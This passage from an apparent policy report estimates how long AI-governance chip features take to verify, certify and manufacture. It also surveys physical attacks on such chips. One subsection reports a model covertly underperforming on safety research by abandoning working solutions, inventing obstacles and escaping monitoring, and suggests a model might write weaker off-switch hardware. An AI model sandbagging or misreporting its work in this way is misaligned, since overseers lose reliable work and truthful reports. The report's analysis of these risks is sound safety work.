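The first question is probably the hardest for an outside team. If an accelerator has five kinds of arithmetic unit and one of them sends no signal, the proof still holds, but the counter misses all of that unit's work. Only someone with access to the accelerator's design can check thoroughly for missing signals.

### Signs of rushed verification

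Late projects put pressure on verification because it is one of the last tasks before tape-out. A planner outside the design team can look for several warning signs:

- Coverage jumps because the team has removed difficult situations from the list, without giving reasons in writing.
- Tests pass because someone has switched off a check. This can happen even in a mature design. In OpenTitan's random number generator, the error test turns off the check for fatal alerts.
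- The team counts a property as proved when the formal tool ran out of time, or when the situation it describes can never occur.
- Engineers are still finding serious bugs at the same rate as a month earlier, but the tape-out date has not moved.
- The requirements keep changing after the RTL freeze. In an analysis of the 2020 survey, Foster, Siemens' chief verification scientist, called changing, incorrect and incomplete specifications a common theme among engineers and managers.
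- Nobody has run the complete firmware with the whole chip on an emulator.
- The same AI model wrote the circuit and the expected results, and no person has checked those results against the rule.

The team can check the tests by inserting bugs on purpose and counting how many they catch. This is more informative than the number of passing tests, which is little reassurance when an AI agent can write thousands overnight. For example, the team could make a usage counter skip one operation in a million, ignore one type of arithmetic or lose its total during a reset. If the regression tests still pass with any of these bugs in place, the design is not ready for tape-out.

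## Testing security and trusting an AI-made design

Besides passing functional verification, a governance feature has to keep working while someone tries to defeat it. Most security hardware protects an owner against outsiders, but an operating licence or a usage counter restricts the owner, who can keep the chip in a private building for years and try one attack after another.

### Who might attack

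Petrie and Aarne expect different attackers for different uses. Under domestic regulation, the likely attacker is a company that wants to cheat without getting caught. It would probably involve only a few trusted employees, since any of them might report the cheating, although dozens of people took part when Volkswagen rigged its emissions tests. A state that secretly breaks a treaty could assign hundreds of specialists to the attack, while one that breaks it openly could assign thousands and then use any flaw they find on every chip it owns.

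The number of chips an attacker needs also matters. A thief who wants a model's weights may have to break into only one device, but a developer who wants to escape a limit on large training runs has to defeat thousands. Petrie designed the embedded off-switch mainly to stop a secret project with about $1 billion from unlocking 10,000 chips or more. That budget allows $100,000 per chip for 10,000 chips, which is probably more than they cost new, but only $1,000 per chip for a million. Testers should therefore estimate what each additional chip would cost an attacker, as well as check whether an attack works once.

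In *flexHEG*, a talk on what such a system must do, Dalrymple (2025) argues that owners must be able to trust the device not to spy on them or alter their work, and that governments must be able to trust it to block forbidden computations. Testers therefore have to look for hidden ways to get data out of the chip as well as ways around the rules.

### Physical attacks and outside testers

A usage counter that passes every functional test can still fail in several ways:

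| Attack | What could happen to the counter | What testers need |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw in the logic or firmware | An unusual series of commands resets the total | RTL, firmware and an emulator |
| Leaked signals | Power use or radio emissions reveal the key that signs the counter's reports | Finished chips and measuring equipment |
| Induced faults | A brief voltage disturbance or laser pulse makes the chip skip a check | Finished chips, some of which will break |
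| Opening the package | Someone alters the wiring or reads a key directly | Complete enclosures that testers can destroy |
| Supply-chain substitution | Someone swaps in a chip with a hidden weakness | Random samples from production to compare with the design |

Only the first row mainly concerns code. RTL does not describe heat, voltage or radio waves, and two layouts of the same RTL can leak different amounts of information. Most security testing therefore must wait for the first manufactured samples. If testers then find a serious flaw in the chip itself, the project needs a respin.

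Outside teams matter because designers tend to test for the attacks they had in mind. Petrie and Aarne want an independent team to attack the enclosure under realistic data-centre conditions, including repairs, since a maintenance visit could hide tampering. They expect a simple tamper-evident enclosure to take one to three years to develop.

Good test results may not show whether a device could withstand an attack by a state. When Petrie and Aarne wrote their 2025 report, only four products on sale had the highest rating under FIPS 140, a government security standard. Their makers, IBM and Private Machines, publish little about how the protection works. Nobody has publicly broken these products, though researchers have broken an older IBM device. Petrie and Aarne still think a state could probably defeat the best current enclosures, at a cost per device that is hard to estimate.

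### How long certification takes

A regulator may want an official certificate as well as a private test. FIPS 140-3, the current version of the FIPS 140 standard, covers devices that encrypt data or hold secret keys, and has four security levels. Common Criteria is a more general international standard for checking a product's security claims. A guarantee processor would hold keys and sign reports, so FIPS 140-3 is a natural choice.

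The manufacturer first hires an accredited laboratory. According to *Modules In Process*, from the US standards agency NIST, the laboratory must normally have the device and all its documents for testing. The laboratory sends its results to a joint US and Canadian programme, whose reviewers return comments until they are satisfied. Lawlor (2025), in a presentation for the OpenSSL conference, estimates that certification at the lowest level typically takes about a year, with testing taking only two to four months of that.

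The website sec-certs tracks how long products stay on NIST's list after laboratory testing. Its *FIPS 140 MIP entry* for the security engine of Amazon's Nitro card, which is similar to the network-card version of a flexHEG, shows at least 377 days on the list. The site also recorded at least 341 days for Intel's FNIC Control Plane module.

| Stage after laboratory testing | Nitro card (days) | Intel module (days) |
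|---|---|---|
| Waiting for review | 329 | 250 |
| Under review | 25 | 50 |
| Laboratory answers comments | 9 | 40 |
| Reviewers consider the answers | 14 | 1 |
| Total | 377 | 341 |

An AI tool that helped the laboratory write its answers could have saved the Nitro card at most nine days. Hiring more reviewers or automating the review could have saved far more. Celi, Calis and colleagues acknowledge in *Automation of the NIST Cryptographic Module Validation Program* that the review process has struggled to keep up with demand. Their project has developed ways to submit test evidence in a standard form that software can process.

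The queue now looks shorter. NIST's *Modules In Process List* (2026) shows 13 publicly named products waiting for review on 30 November. Nine had joined that stage since late October, and the other four, all SK hynix storage drives, had been there since 2025. A shorter queue doesn't guarantee a quick certificate, however. According to Archer's *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP* (2026), SafeLogic submitted a software product on 19 May, after it had passed its laboratory tests. On 30 November the reviewers were still considering the answers to their comments.

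The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Canadian Common Criteria Program Instructions* (2023) sets deadlines for Common Criteria evaluations. The laboratory first checks the document that defines the product's security claims, and the centre then lists the product. The laboratory must analyse the design within two months of the listing, finish functional and penetration testing within four and a half months, and complete the evaluation within six. It must normally test on its own premises.

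Those six months are probably optimistic for governance hardware. The Canadian programme normally accepts evaluations only up to level 2 of seven, and considers levels 3 and 4 case by case. A feature that has to resist a state would presumably need a deeper evaluation. The centre also requires a FIPS 140 certificate for evaluations at these levels if the product's main purpose is cryptography, so the evaluation may have to wait for the certificate.

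A planner should allow about a year for certification after the first good samples arrive. If the law requires a certificate before chips can ship, that year adds to the lead time. If manufacturers can ship first, certification can run alongside production, but a flaw found late would affect chips that customers already have.

### Where AI helps

AI can look for security flaws in the RTL before the chip is made. An LLM can check a design against a public catalogue of common hardware weaknesses, such as a debugging port that exposes secrets. *Lessons from the Hardware Hacking Competitions* (2026) describes a procedure in which the LLM first narrows the search to security-relevant parts of the chip and the weaknesses that could occur there. It then looks for each weakness and writes a property that the circuit should satisfy.

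Measured results depend heavily on the test. *LLMs for Secure Hardware Design and Related Problems* (2026) reports that a system called VeriCWEty identified critical flaws with 89% precision and found the right line 96% of the time. But Peng, Guo and colleagues argue in *SecRTL-Bench* (2026) that most tests use simplified circuits. They used AI agents to plant 413 flaws in real open-source designs, including OpenTitan, and confirmed by simulation that each flaw caused a security violation. They then tested nine models on detecting, locating and repairing the flaws with the help of the catalogue. The table shows three of the models.

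| Model | Detection score | Repaired | Repaired when told the flaw and its location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.9% | 25.7% | 72.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 73.9% | 70.9% | 97.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 69.3% | 60.5% | 93.0% |

The detection score also covers 270 designs without a planted flaw. If it counts every design equally, a program that labeled every design flawed would score about 60%, so 73.9% is only about 14 points better than that. Opus 5.5 did much better, but it rarely found the exact lines containing the flaw. An engineer who learns only that a design is flawed still has to find the flaw, which is most of the work.

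Repairs also need security tests. About 42% of Opus 5.5's repairs preserved the circuit's normal function, but only 28% passed the security test, so some kept the circuit working but left the flaw in place. The benchmark may be easier than a real audit. Of the 413 flaws, 331 involved a single line, and a state hiding a back door would probably make it harder to find.

Formal tools can prove some security properties outright. An information-flow property limits what a secret can influence. For example, the key that signs a counter's reports should never affect the debugging port. Engineers can give a formal tool two copies of the circuit with the same inputs *x* but different keys, *k*<sub>1</sub> and *k*<sub>2</sub>. The tool then tries to prove that in every clock cycle

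port(*x*, *k*<sub>1</sub>) = port(*x*, *k*<sub>2</sub>).

If this always holds, nobody can learn anything about the key from the port's digital output. An LLM can draft the properties and suggest which secrets and outputs to compare, but it might overlook a secret. People also have to decide which information flows are legitimate, since the signature has to depend on the key. It is therefore hard to predict how much time an LLM saves here.

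Engineers can also simulate some leaks before manufacture. A common method estimates power use from the number of bits that change at each step. If a register goes from 0000 to 1011, three bits change, so the model assigns that step a power value of 3. They repeat the simulation with many inputs and check whether the power traces reveal the key. Testing a well-protected design may take thousands or millions of traces, so the simulator's speed matters.

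Burghoorn, Buhan and Batina (2026) built *Vogls*, a simulator for testing chip security. It runs the set-up once, copies the state of the circuit, and simulates only the few relevant steps for each new input. Even without this shortcut, it was 5.9 times faster than the open-source simulator Icarus Verilog on an AES encryption circuit with realistic delays. The researchers also recovered a secret key from simulated traces. An AI agent could use a simulator like Vogls, which is not itself an AI tool, to test many protective changes overnight.

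Simulation cannot prove that a chip is safe. Burghoorn and colleagues note that a leak can appear at one level of detail and not at another. Simulation mainly helps the schedule by letting engineers fix some leaks before tape-out instead of finding them in the first samples.

### Tests that still take months

An enclosure has to detect tampering for as long as the accelerator is in use, despite heat, vibration and an ageing battery. Engineers can speed up some ageing by raising the temperature. A standard formula gives the speed-up as

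exp[(*E*/*k*)(1/*T*<sub>use</sub> − 1/*T*<sub>test</sub>)],

where *E* is the energy needed to start the ageing process, *k* is Boltzmann's constant, and the temperatures are in kelvin. Suppose *E* is 0.7 electronvolts, the enclosure normally runs at 55°C, and engineers test it at 85°C. It then ages about eight times faster, so five years of use takes about seven and a half months to reproduce. A hotter test would be shorter but might melt an adhesive or damage a battery that would have lasted in normal use.

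Measuring the false-alarm rate takes even more testing, because an enclosure that disables its accelerator by mistake can destroy expensive equipment. With 100,000 enclosures, a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000 per year would disable 100 accelerators every year. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is lower than that, engineers need about 3,000 enclosure-years without a single false alarm. They could run 3,000 enclosures for one year or 6,000 for six months. AI might design a better enclosure or analyse the results, but it cannot replace this testing.

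AI also does little to build trust between rival states. If one side's model examines a guarantee processor and finds no back door, the other side may suspect its rival trained the model to overlook one. Each side can run its own model on the same public design, which might help their experts find problems to discuss, but the experts still need physical access to the chips and enclosures.

### Trusting AI-written RTL and closed tools

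Under Petrie and Aarne's design goals, outsiders must be able to verify that a flexHEG has no back doors. A public design can meet that standard whether a person or an AI wrote the RTL. But an AI agent can produce code much faster than auditors can read it, and the company that trained the agent becomes another party to trust. It would be sensible to keep the guarantee processor small and publish its specification, tests and proofs with the RTL.

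Even when the RTL is published, outsiders cannot check whether the leading EDA tools add or remove something while producing the finished layout, because those tools are closed. This problem is older than AI agents, but an agent that runs the whole process leaves fewer engineers watching the intermediate results.

Auditors can examine the output instead of the software. An equivalence checker from a different supplier can test whether the final gates do what the public RTL describes. Auditors can also independently convert the RTL into gates a second time, using open tools such as Yosys. These checks cover the digital logic but can miss a circuit that leaks information through its power use. Inspectors also need to image randomly chosen chips and compare the images with the approved layout.

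Another option is to use three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and follow the majority. If one has a back door, the other two can outvote it. This takes more space and power, and a mistake in the specification could still affect all three.

### A designer that quietly does worse work

AI models could also be unreliable designers without anyone intending it. In November 2026 OpenAI reported, in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without saying so. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 10% of the graded items when the instructions presented the work as safety research and about 16% when they presented it as AI capabilities research.

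The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed almost no difference. The difference in the newer model was associated with its ethical doubts and grew during reinforcement learning, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause. OpenAI's monitoring systems mostly missed the behaviour. OpenAI says an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors.

OpenAI did not test chip design, so applying its findings to governance hardware is an inference. A model with doubts about an AI off-switch might plausibly write weaker RTL or less thorough tests for it. The reported behaviour was leaving work unfinished, which is milder than sabotage such as hiding a flaw. A team could look for the same effect by having a model design the same circuit under two descriptions, for example as a billing meter and as a limit on AI training. If the quality differs, the team should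 use another model or check the work more closely.

A good reply to this concern is that a designer's motives matter less when someone else can check the result. A proof checker verifies every step of a proof, whoever wrote it. Dalrymple points to a project that the US defence research agency DARPA ran between 2013 and 2017, which he says showed that software without exploitable bugs is possible. He expects AI to make such proofs much cheaper to produce. A model that has to prove that a counter never undercounts cannot pass the check by doing the work badly.

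A proof covers only the properties that someone has asked for. An uncooperative model could leave an important property off the list, and a digital proof doesn't cover heat or radio emissions. Dalrymple is less certain that engineers can secure hardware against physical attacks. The people who write the rule should therefore choose the main properties, and a separate team should look for missing ones. This checking takes time, so a programme gets the full speed of an AI designer only if it is willing to trust the AI.

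### Cryptography that fails after tape-out

A chip can also become insecure because someone discovers new mathematics. In July 2026 Anthropic reported, in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, that its Claude Mythos Preview model and one researcher had found an attack on HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures designed to resist quantum computers. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. The attack effectively halves its key strength, which would cut the work of breaking a key with 128 bits of strength from 2<sup>128</sup> steps to 2<sup>64</sup>. The model needed 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs, and HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026).

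Nobody had deployed HAWK, so the damage was small. But a chip designer who had built it into a governance feature would have had to respin the design, or replace the chips if they were already in use.

The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December 2026, disclosed that each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms. They said that there was no immediate threat to the public and that the newer US post-quantum standards, which are meant to resist quantum computers, were unaffected. Both companies plan to finish their own switch to those standards in the first half of 2027.

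Petrie's main off-switch design uses ECDSA, a common signature method that is not one of the post-quantum standards, and it is unclear from the statement whether ECDSA is affected. A new design should probably use one of the post-quantum standards, as Dalrymple recommended in 2025. But HAWK was also meant to resist quantum computers, so chip designers should still be able to replace whatever algorithm the chip uses.

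| Where the algorithm runs | How to replace it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| One dedicated circuit | Make a new chip | None at first, but a broken algorithm means a respin |
| Two dedicated circuits | Switch to the second algorithm | More area, and engineers must verify both |
| Firmware on a small processor | Install a signed update | Lower speed, more memory and a secure way to update |
| Programmable logic | Load a new configuration | Larger, slower circuits that use more power |

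The best choice depends on how often the chip uses the algorithm. A guarantee processor may check a licence or sign a report only a few times a day, so it can do this in firmware. Encrypting an 800-gigabit network link requires dedicated circuits. A designer could therefore make the signature algorithm easy to replace, and add a second encryption circuit only if buyers will accept the extra chip area.

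The update system needs protection from the same problem. If the chip accepts new firmware with a single signature, an attacker who breaks that signature method can install any firmware. The chip could require two signatures that rely on different mathematics. An attacker would then have to break both, though engineers would have more code to verify and the authorities would have to guard two sets of keys.

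Replaceability is harder to fit into the tiny blocks of an embedded off-switch. A signature under ML-DSA, a post-quantum standard, is at least 2,420 bytes long, compared with 64 for a typical ECDSA signature. Storing it in ordinary memory, at six transistors per bit, would take about 116,000 transistors, nearly three times as many as in Petrie's whole block. Engineers might avoid this by sharing memory between blocks or checking the signature in pieces, but either would complicate the design.

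Petrie suggests using several kinds of block on the same chip, so that breaking one algorithm would unlock only some of the blocks. One kind would use no cryptography at all. The block and the authoriser would share 10,000 secret bits, and each monthly licence would have to contain 50 of those bits, which the block would choose at random. After five years and about 100 licences, an attacker who had recorded them all would know at most half of the bits. About 25 of the next 50 would still be unknown, so guessing them could take 2<sup>25</sup> attempts, or roughly a year at one per second. However, the chip has to store a secret that an attacker might extract, whereas an ECDSA block stores only a public key.

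Suppose making the cryptography replaceable adds a month of design and verification, and a broken algorithm would otherwise force an eight-month respin. The extra month saves time on average if the chance of a break before the chips ship is more than one in eight. If the break came later and operators had to replace the installed chips, the delay could be four years, near the low end of Petrie and Aarne's estimate for integrated hardware. The break-even chance would then be about 2%.

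## Making, packaging and testing the chips

A chip usually takes another year or more after tape-out to reach volume production. Design tools hardly affect this period, because the factory has to build the chip one layer at a time and the leading factories have more orders than they can fill. A customer who pays more or gets priority can reduce the time a chip spends waiting, but not the time it takes to process.

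### Why a wafer takes months

The factory first needs a set of masks to print the circuit pattern. Light blurs at the edges of very small shapes, so software calculates distorted shapes that will print correctly. Mask makers then write and inspect each mask.

To build a layer, machines coat the wafer with a light-sensitive film, project the pattern onto it, etch or add material, clean the surface and measure the result. AnandTech's *TSMC Roadmap Update* puts TSMC's first 3 nm process at well over 1,000 steps. Each layer has to line up with the one below. The transistors also have to be made before the metal wires, because the heat used to make them would damage the metal. Extra machines let a factory process more wafers at once, but they can't build two layers of the same wafer simultaneously.

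Processing a wafer takes months, mostly spent on waiting and on steps other than extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints the finest layers. SemiAnalysis estimated that a 3 nm wafer needs 30–35 EUV exposures and that ten EUV machines could handle about 15,000 such wafers a month. That is roughly one exposure per machine per minute, or about half an hour of EUV exposure per wafer.

Wafers travel in lots, typically of 25, and return repeatedly to the same kinds of machine, so lots at different stages compete for the same machines. *Modelling and Control of Production Systems based on Observed Inter-event Times* (2022), a thesis that uses data from a Bosch factory, lists these repeat visits and unreliable machines among the reasons the total time a lot takes is hard to predict.

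A simple queueing model shows why busy factories are slow. If a machine takes an average time *s* per lot and is busy for a fraction *u* of the time, a lot waits on average

*s* × *u* / (1 − *u*).

When a machine is in use 80% of the time, a lot that needs an hour on it waits four hours. At 95%, the lot waits 19 hours. SIA's *Increasing Chip Production* (2022) says that a new factory takes 18–24 months to build, so in the short term the industry can raise output only by running existing factories fuller. Each chip then takes longer to finish.

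Processing is also getting slower. SEMI, an industry association, reports in *From Latency to Reaction* (2025) that the average time a wafer spends in the factory has grown by 14.8% a year since 2020, roughly doubling in five years. SEMI attributes this partly to more complex processes and tighter quality control.

### From tape-out to volume

Making a wafer on a leading process already took over 100 days in 2022, according to 3DTested's *TSMC's First 3nm ICs in Q1 2023, 3nm Extended Node Incoming*. TSMC began volume production at 3 nm in the second half of that year, but its chief executive, C.C. Wei, told investors not to expect revenue until early 2023 because the wafers would take that long to finish. The 2 nm process probably takes at least as long.

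Industry-wide estimates vary widely. ECIA, a trade association for electronic components, gives manufacturing times from an average of 12 weeks to more than six months, and says final assembly and testing can add four to eight weeks. Renesas, which makes many simpler chips, allows 16–18 weeks for the wafers and 8–10 weeks for packaging and testing, according to Silicon Forward's *The Semiconductor Chip Manufacturing Process*.

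The table combines these figures for a leading accelerator. The ranges for masks and bring-up are planning assumptions. Reliability tests can run alongside bring-up. A common one keeps chips hot for 1,000 hours, or about six weeks.

| Step after tape-out | Weeks |
|---|---|
| Prepare the masks | 2–4 |
| Process the first wafers | 15–26 |
| Package and test the samples | 4–10 |
| Bring-up and reliability tests | 8–16 |
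| Process the first production wafers | 15–26 |
| Package and test them | 4–10 |
| **Total** | **48–92** |

The first production chips therefore arrive about 11 to 21 months after tape-out. A company in a hurry can start the production wafers as soon as the samples arrive, which reduces the lower total to 40 weeks. If bring-up then reveals a serious fault, the company may have to scrap those wafers.

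A chip on a completely new process takes longer. TSMC plans trial production of A14, the generation after 2 nm, in 2027 and volume production in 2028. A governance block inside an accelerator that uses A14 would not be available until both the process and the chip were ready.

How quickly production reaches volume depends mostly on how many wafers the customer gets. If a wafer yields 30 working accelerator chips, a programme that needs 100,000 chips needs about 3,300 wafers. At 500 wafers a month, the last wafer would start nearly seven months after the first, however quickly the design was finished. Socionext, a Japanese chip designer, completed two tape-outs of stacked chips in seven months using AI-assisted tools, but SemiWiki expects yield, testing and packaging capacity to determine whether such speed leads to volume shipments.

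### What priority can change

Factories can move urgent lots to the front of every queue. In *Semiconductor Fab Scheduling with Self-Supervised and Reinforcement Learning*, Tassel, Kovács and colleagues (2023) measured the effect in two simulated factories, each with over 1,000 machines and products that need at least 500 steps. They also trained a neural network to decide which lot goes next. The table shows the average number of days lots spent in the factory.

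| Lots | Minimum without waiting | Best standard rule | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top priority, two-product factory | 24.8 | 33.9 | 33.6 |
| Regular, two-product factory | 17.3 | 70.8 | 52.2 |
| Regular, ten-product factory | 17.3 | 52.3 | 44.2 |

Under the standard rule, regular lots in the two-product factory spend about 76% of their time waiting, and top-priority lots only 27%. The priority lots need more processing but still finish in less than half the time. Even with priority, they take at least 24.8 days because they still have to wait for a machine to finish its current lot or be repaired. Some layers also have to be printed on the same lithography machine as an earlier layer, even if another machine is free.

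In simulation, the neural network cut the time for regular lots by 26% in one factory and 15.5% in the other, a large gain from software alone. Tassel and colleagues expect that factory staff would need convincing before they followed its decisions. The network cut the time for priority lots by less than half a day. A governance programme would probably want priority for its first samples, in which case AI scheduling would save it very little time.

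Priority also works only for a few lots at a time. One or two lots are enough for samples, but a million accelerators at 30 per wafer would need over 1,300 lots. The simulated two-product factory starts with about 3,600 lots in progress. If more than a third of them had top priority, the priority lots would mostly be waiting for each other.

### Shortages in 2026

The chip designer needs a share of the factory's capacity before the factory can start any wafers. In TSMC's July earnings call (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026), Wei called the gap between demand and supply "so big". The gap was still large in October. *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (郑, 2026) reports that Wei could not tell whether it would widen or narrow, because customers kept raising their orders while TSMC expanded.

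TSMC does not usually expand a process that has reached its target capacity, but it is making an exception for 3 nm. 张 reports in *台积电法说会* that TSMC expects to start production at new 3 nm factories in Tainan in the first half of 2027 and in Arizona in the third quarter. Another factory in Tainan and one in Japan should follow in 2028. TSMC also plans to more than double its annual 2 nm capacity in 2027. A governance programme may therefore find it easier to get wafers in 2028 than in early 2027, although Wei expects demand to stay strong until 2029 or 2030.

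Packaging is a separate bottleneck. Most leading accelerators need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor. TSMC's method, CoWoS, mounts the processor and the memory on a shared piece of silicon with very fine wiring. A package can't be finished until every part has arrived, and one bad connection can waste all the parts. If a package has two processor chips and eight memory stacks, and each connects successfully 99% of the time, about 10% of packages fail.

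Wei said in July that TSMC's packaging capacity was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth". AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) estimates 130,000 CoWoS wafers a month by the end of 2026 and reports a plan for 260,000 by 2028. Chen's *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (2026) reports that new packaging equipment takes at least seven to nine months to arrive. HardverFokusz.hu's *Drágulhat a TSMC fejlett chipcsomagolása* (2026) reports that new plants need three years to reach full output, and that TSMC may raise its CoWoS prices by up to 20%.

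Doubling the number of wafers won't necessarily double the number of accelerators, because the packages are growing. TSMC now makes packages five times as large as the biggest area a lithography machine can print at once, and is developing versions nine and 14 times as large as that area. If the typical package grew from five times that area to nine, twice as many wafers would yield only about 1.1 times as many packages (2 × 5/9). According to HardverFokusz.hu, larger packages with more memory also slow down the equipment and take longer to test.

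HBM is scarce partly because it needs more than three times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary memory, according to SEMI. SEMI also found that low yields and slow customer approval were holding back supply in 2025. Memory still seemed to be short in 2026. Dell expects a severe memory shortage until 2027, according to an October headline on HardverFokusz.hu, and Wei joked about envying a memory company's 86% gross margin.

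A large buyer or a government can get a better place in these queues. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reports that Nvidia and Apple take most of TSMC's advanced capacity, but that Amazon's chip unit recently got more 3 nm capacity as it taped out more AI chips. Since total capacity is nearly fixed in the short term, another customer presumably got less. TSMC also assumes that customers overstate their needs and checks the progress of their data centres, so a governance programme would need to show convincingly that someone will buy its chips.

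Switching to another supplier is slow. Wei says it takes about five years to learn a new foundry's process, prepare the capacity and reach volume. His estimate is partly a sales argument, but a design for one foundry's process does need a new layout for another's. Packaging is easier to move, and Wei said he would welcome Intel's rival method, EMIB. But Chen (2026) reports in *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain* that overflow demand from TSMC is already reaching other foundries, packaging firms and test companies.

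### Sending a chip back to the factory

If bring-up reveals a fault that firmware cannot fix, the project needs a respin. How long this takes depends on which layers have to change. Engineers can repair some faults by rewiring existing gates, including spare ones added for this purpose, and then they need new masks only for some of the metal layers. If the factory has kept a few wafers with finished transistors but no metal, it can use those for the corrected chips and skip the steps that make the transistors.

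If the usage counter counts a multiply-accumulate as one operation instead of two, a change to the wiring might be enough to fix it, because doubling a binary number moves every bit up one place. But if the counter has too few bits, or a type of arithmetic unit has no circuit to report its work, the engineers probably need new transistors and a full set of masks.

The table gives estimates for both kinds of respin. They are based on the assumptions that the metal layers take about half of a 15-week process and that the factory has kept suitable wafers. The times for repairs and masks are also assumptions.

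| Step | Metal layers only (weeks) | All layers (weeks) |
|---|---|---|
| Find the fault, fix it and recheck the design | 4–8 | 4–8 |
| Make new masks | 2–4 | 2–4 |
| Process the wafers | 7–8 | 15 |
| Package and test | 4–8 | 4–8 |
| **Total** | **17–28** | **25–35** |

If no half-finished wafers are available, changing only the metal layers saves money but little time. *Design Conductor* puts the cost of a whole tape-out in the tens of millions of dollars. If a full set of masks cost $20 million and a repair replaced a quarter of them by value, the new masks would cost $5 million. *Behind OpenAI's 9-Month Chip*, a blog article on AI in chipmaking, says that a design error routinely costs millions of dollars and causes months of delay.

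One missed fault can therefore cancel a large saving in design time. Suppose AI tools reduce the design time from 12 months to eight, but the team misses a fault that requires a full respin. The respin takes six to eight months, so working chips arrive two to four months later than if the team had spent the full 12 months and found the fault before tape-out. Even a metal-only respin would use up the four months saved.

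A fault in a governance feature, such as a usage counter, may not affect the accelerator's ordinary work, so its maker could sell the chip with the feature switched off. The maker would have little commercial reason to use scarce production capacity on another run to fix a feature that few customers want. Unless a contract or a law requires the repair, a working version may not arrive until the next generation of accelerators.

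### AI inside the factory

Factories have used AI and related computing methods for years. The clearest time saving is in the mask calculations. According to *Behind OpenAI's 9-Month Chip*, Nvidia's cuLitho software runs them up to 40 times faster and can finish a mask overnight that used to take two weeks. The software moves the work to GPUs, and 500 GPU servers replace 40,000 ordinary ones. Most of the gain therefore comes from faster hardware rather than from AI. TSMC already uses cuLitho in production, so planners should not count those two weeks as a future saving.

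AI also helps inspect wafers. Scanners flag huge numbers of possible defects, and image-recognition software separates the real ones from noise. *Behind OpenAI's 9-Month Chip* reports that Applied Materials has installed more than 1,500 inspection systems that use machine learning, and that every maker of advanced chips is a customer. This is good evidence that the method works, but sales figures don't measure how many days the systems save.

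Better inspection can increase output by helping engineers find the causes of defects. A simple model gives the share of working chips as

*Y* = exp(−*A* × *D*),

where *A* is the chip's area and *D* is the number of serious defects per unit of area. For an 800 mm² accelerator and 0.1 defects per cm², 45% of the chips work. If engineers reduce the defects by a fifth, 53% work, so the same wafers yield about 17% more accelerators. In a shortage this is as good as 17% more wafers. But no individual wafer comes out sooner, and engineers who change an early step may have to wait weeks for finished chips to show whether the change helped.

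Before tape-out, AI can also predict which parts of a layout will print badly. In their workshop report, Chen and colleagues list this among current uses of AI, along with predicting the printed image and improving yield, but they give no measured gains.

### A guarantee processor on an older process

A separate guarantee processor can avoid most of these shortages. It needs no HBM, fits in an ordinary package, and may not need a leading-edge process. Wei said in July that demand for older processes was "not that strong" outside areas such as power-management chips and image sensors.

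The chip's small size matters even more. If it measures 20 mm², a wafer might yield about 3,000 working chips, so 100,000 chips would need about 35 wafers, or two lots. A factory could give the entire order top priority, which would be impractical for accelerators.

| | Separate chip on an older process | Block inside a leading accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers for 100,000 units | About 35 | About 3,300 |
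| Scarce inputs | Few | Leading-edge wafers, CoWoS and HBM |
| What priority can speed up | The whole order | Samples and small batches |
| Effect of a serious fault | A cheaper respin that leaves the accelerator alone | A delay to the accelerator, or a feature that misses a generation |
| What it can observe | Data that reaches the chip | Potentially everything in the accelerator |

However, an older process is not automatically faster. Renesas's 16–18 weeks for a wafer is as long as the 100-odd days that 3 nm took in 2022. Much of the saving comes from shorter queues. The factories in Tassel and colleagues' simulation are closer to an older process than to 3 nm, and their top-priority lots took about five weeks. At that speed, with two to four weeks for masks and four to ten weeks for packaging and testing, the first samples could arrive in roughly three to four months, compared with about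 five to nine months for the leading accelerator in the first table.

An older process should be good enough for checking licences, signing reports and controlling the secure enclosure, which need little computing power. Encrypting an 800-gigabit network link is much harder. Verkor's agent-designed AES circuit exceeded 400 gigabits per second in a model of a 7 nm process, and it would be slower and larger on an older one. The link also needs very fast input and output circuits, which designers usually build on newer processes. A programme could have an existing network card handle that traffic and use the small chip to hold the keys and check the rules, but it would then have to trust the card's manufacturer.

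## OpenAI's Jalapeño chip: where the time went

OpenAI's Jalapeño is the best-documented case of a company designing a large accelerator quickly with AI's help. It is an inference chip, which runs finished models rather than training new ones. OpenAI says the project went from initial design to tape-out in nine months, and believes no advanced custom chip of this class has been faster. Even so, most of the chips should arrive about two years after tape-out.

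### From the first hires to volume production

*OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026) dates the first hiring and design work to mid-2024 and tape-out to November 2025. Richard Ho, who leads OpenAI's hardware programme, and two colleagues described some of the steps in between at the Hot Chips conference in August 2026 (ServeTheHome, *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026*, 2026). OpenAI plans to deploy the first chips by the end of 2026 (OpenAI, *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference*, 2026).

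| Date | Event | Months from tape-out | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | Hiring and first design work | −16 | Shan and colleagues |
| Late 2024 | Architecture concept | About −12 | ServeTheHome |
| About February 2025 | First RTL | −9 | Counted back from tape-out |
| November 2025 | Tape-out | 0 | Shan and colleagues |
| June 2026 | OpenAI shows working samples | +7 | OpenAI |
| August 2026 | OpenAI publishes benchmarks while the factory makes a second version | +9 | Shan and colleagues |
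| End of 2026 | Planned first deployment | +13 | OpenAI |
| Late 2027 | Most of the planned output | About +25 | Shan and colleagues |

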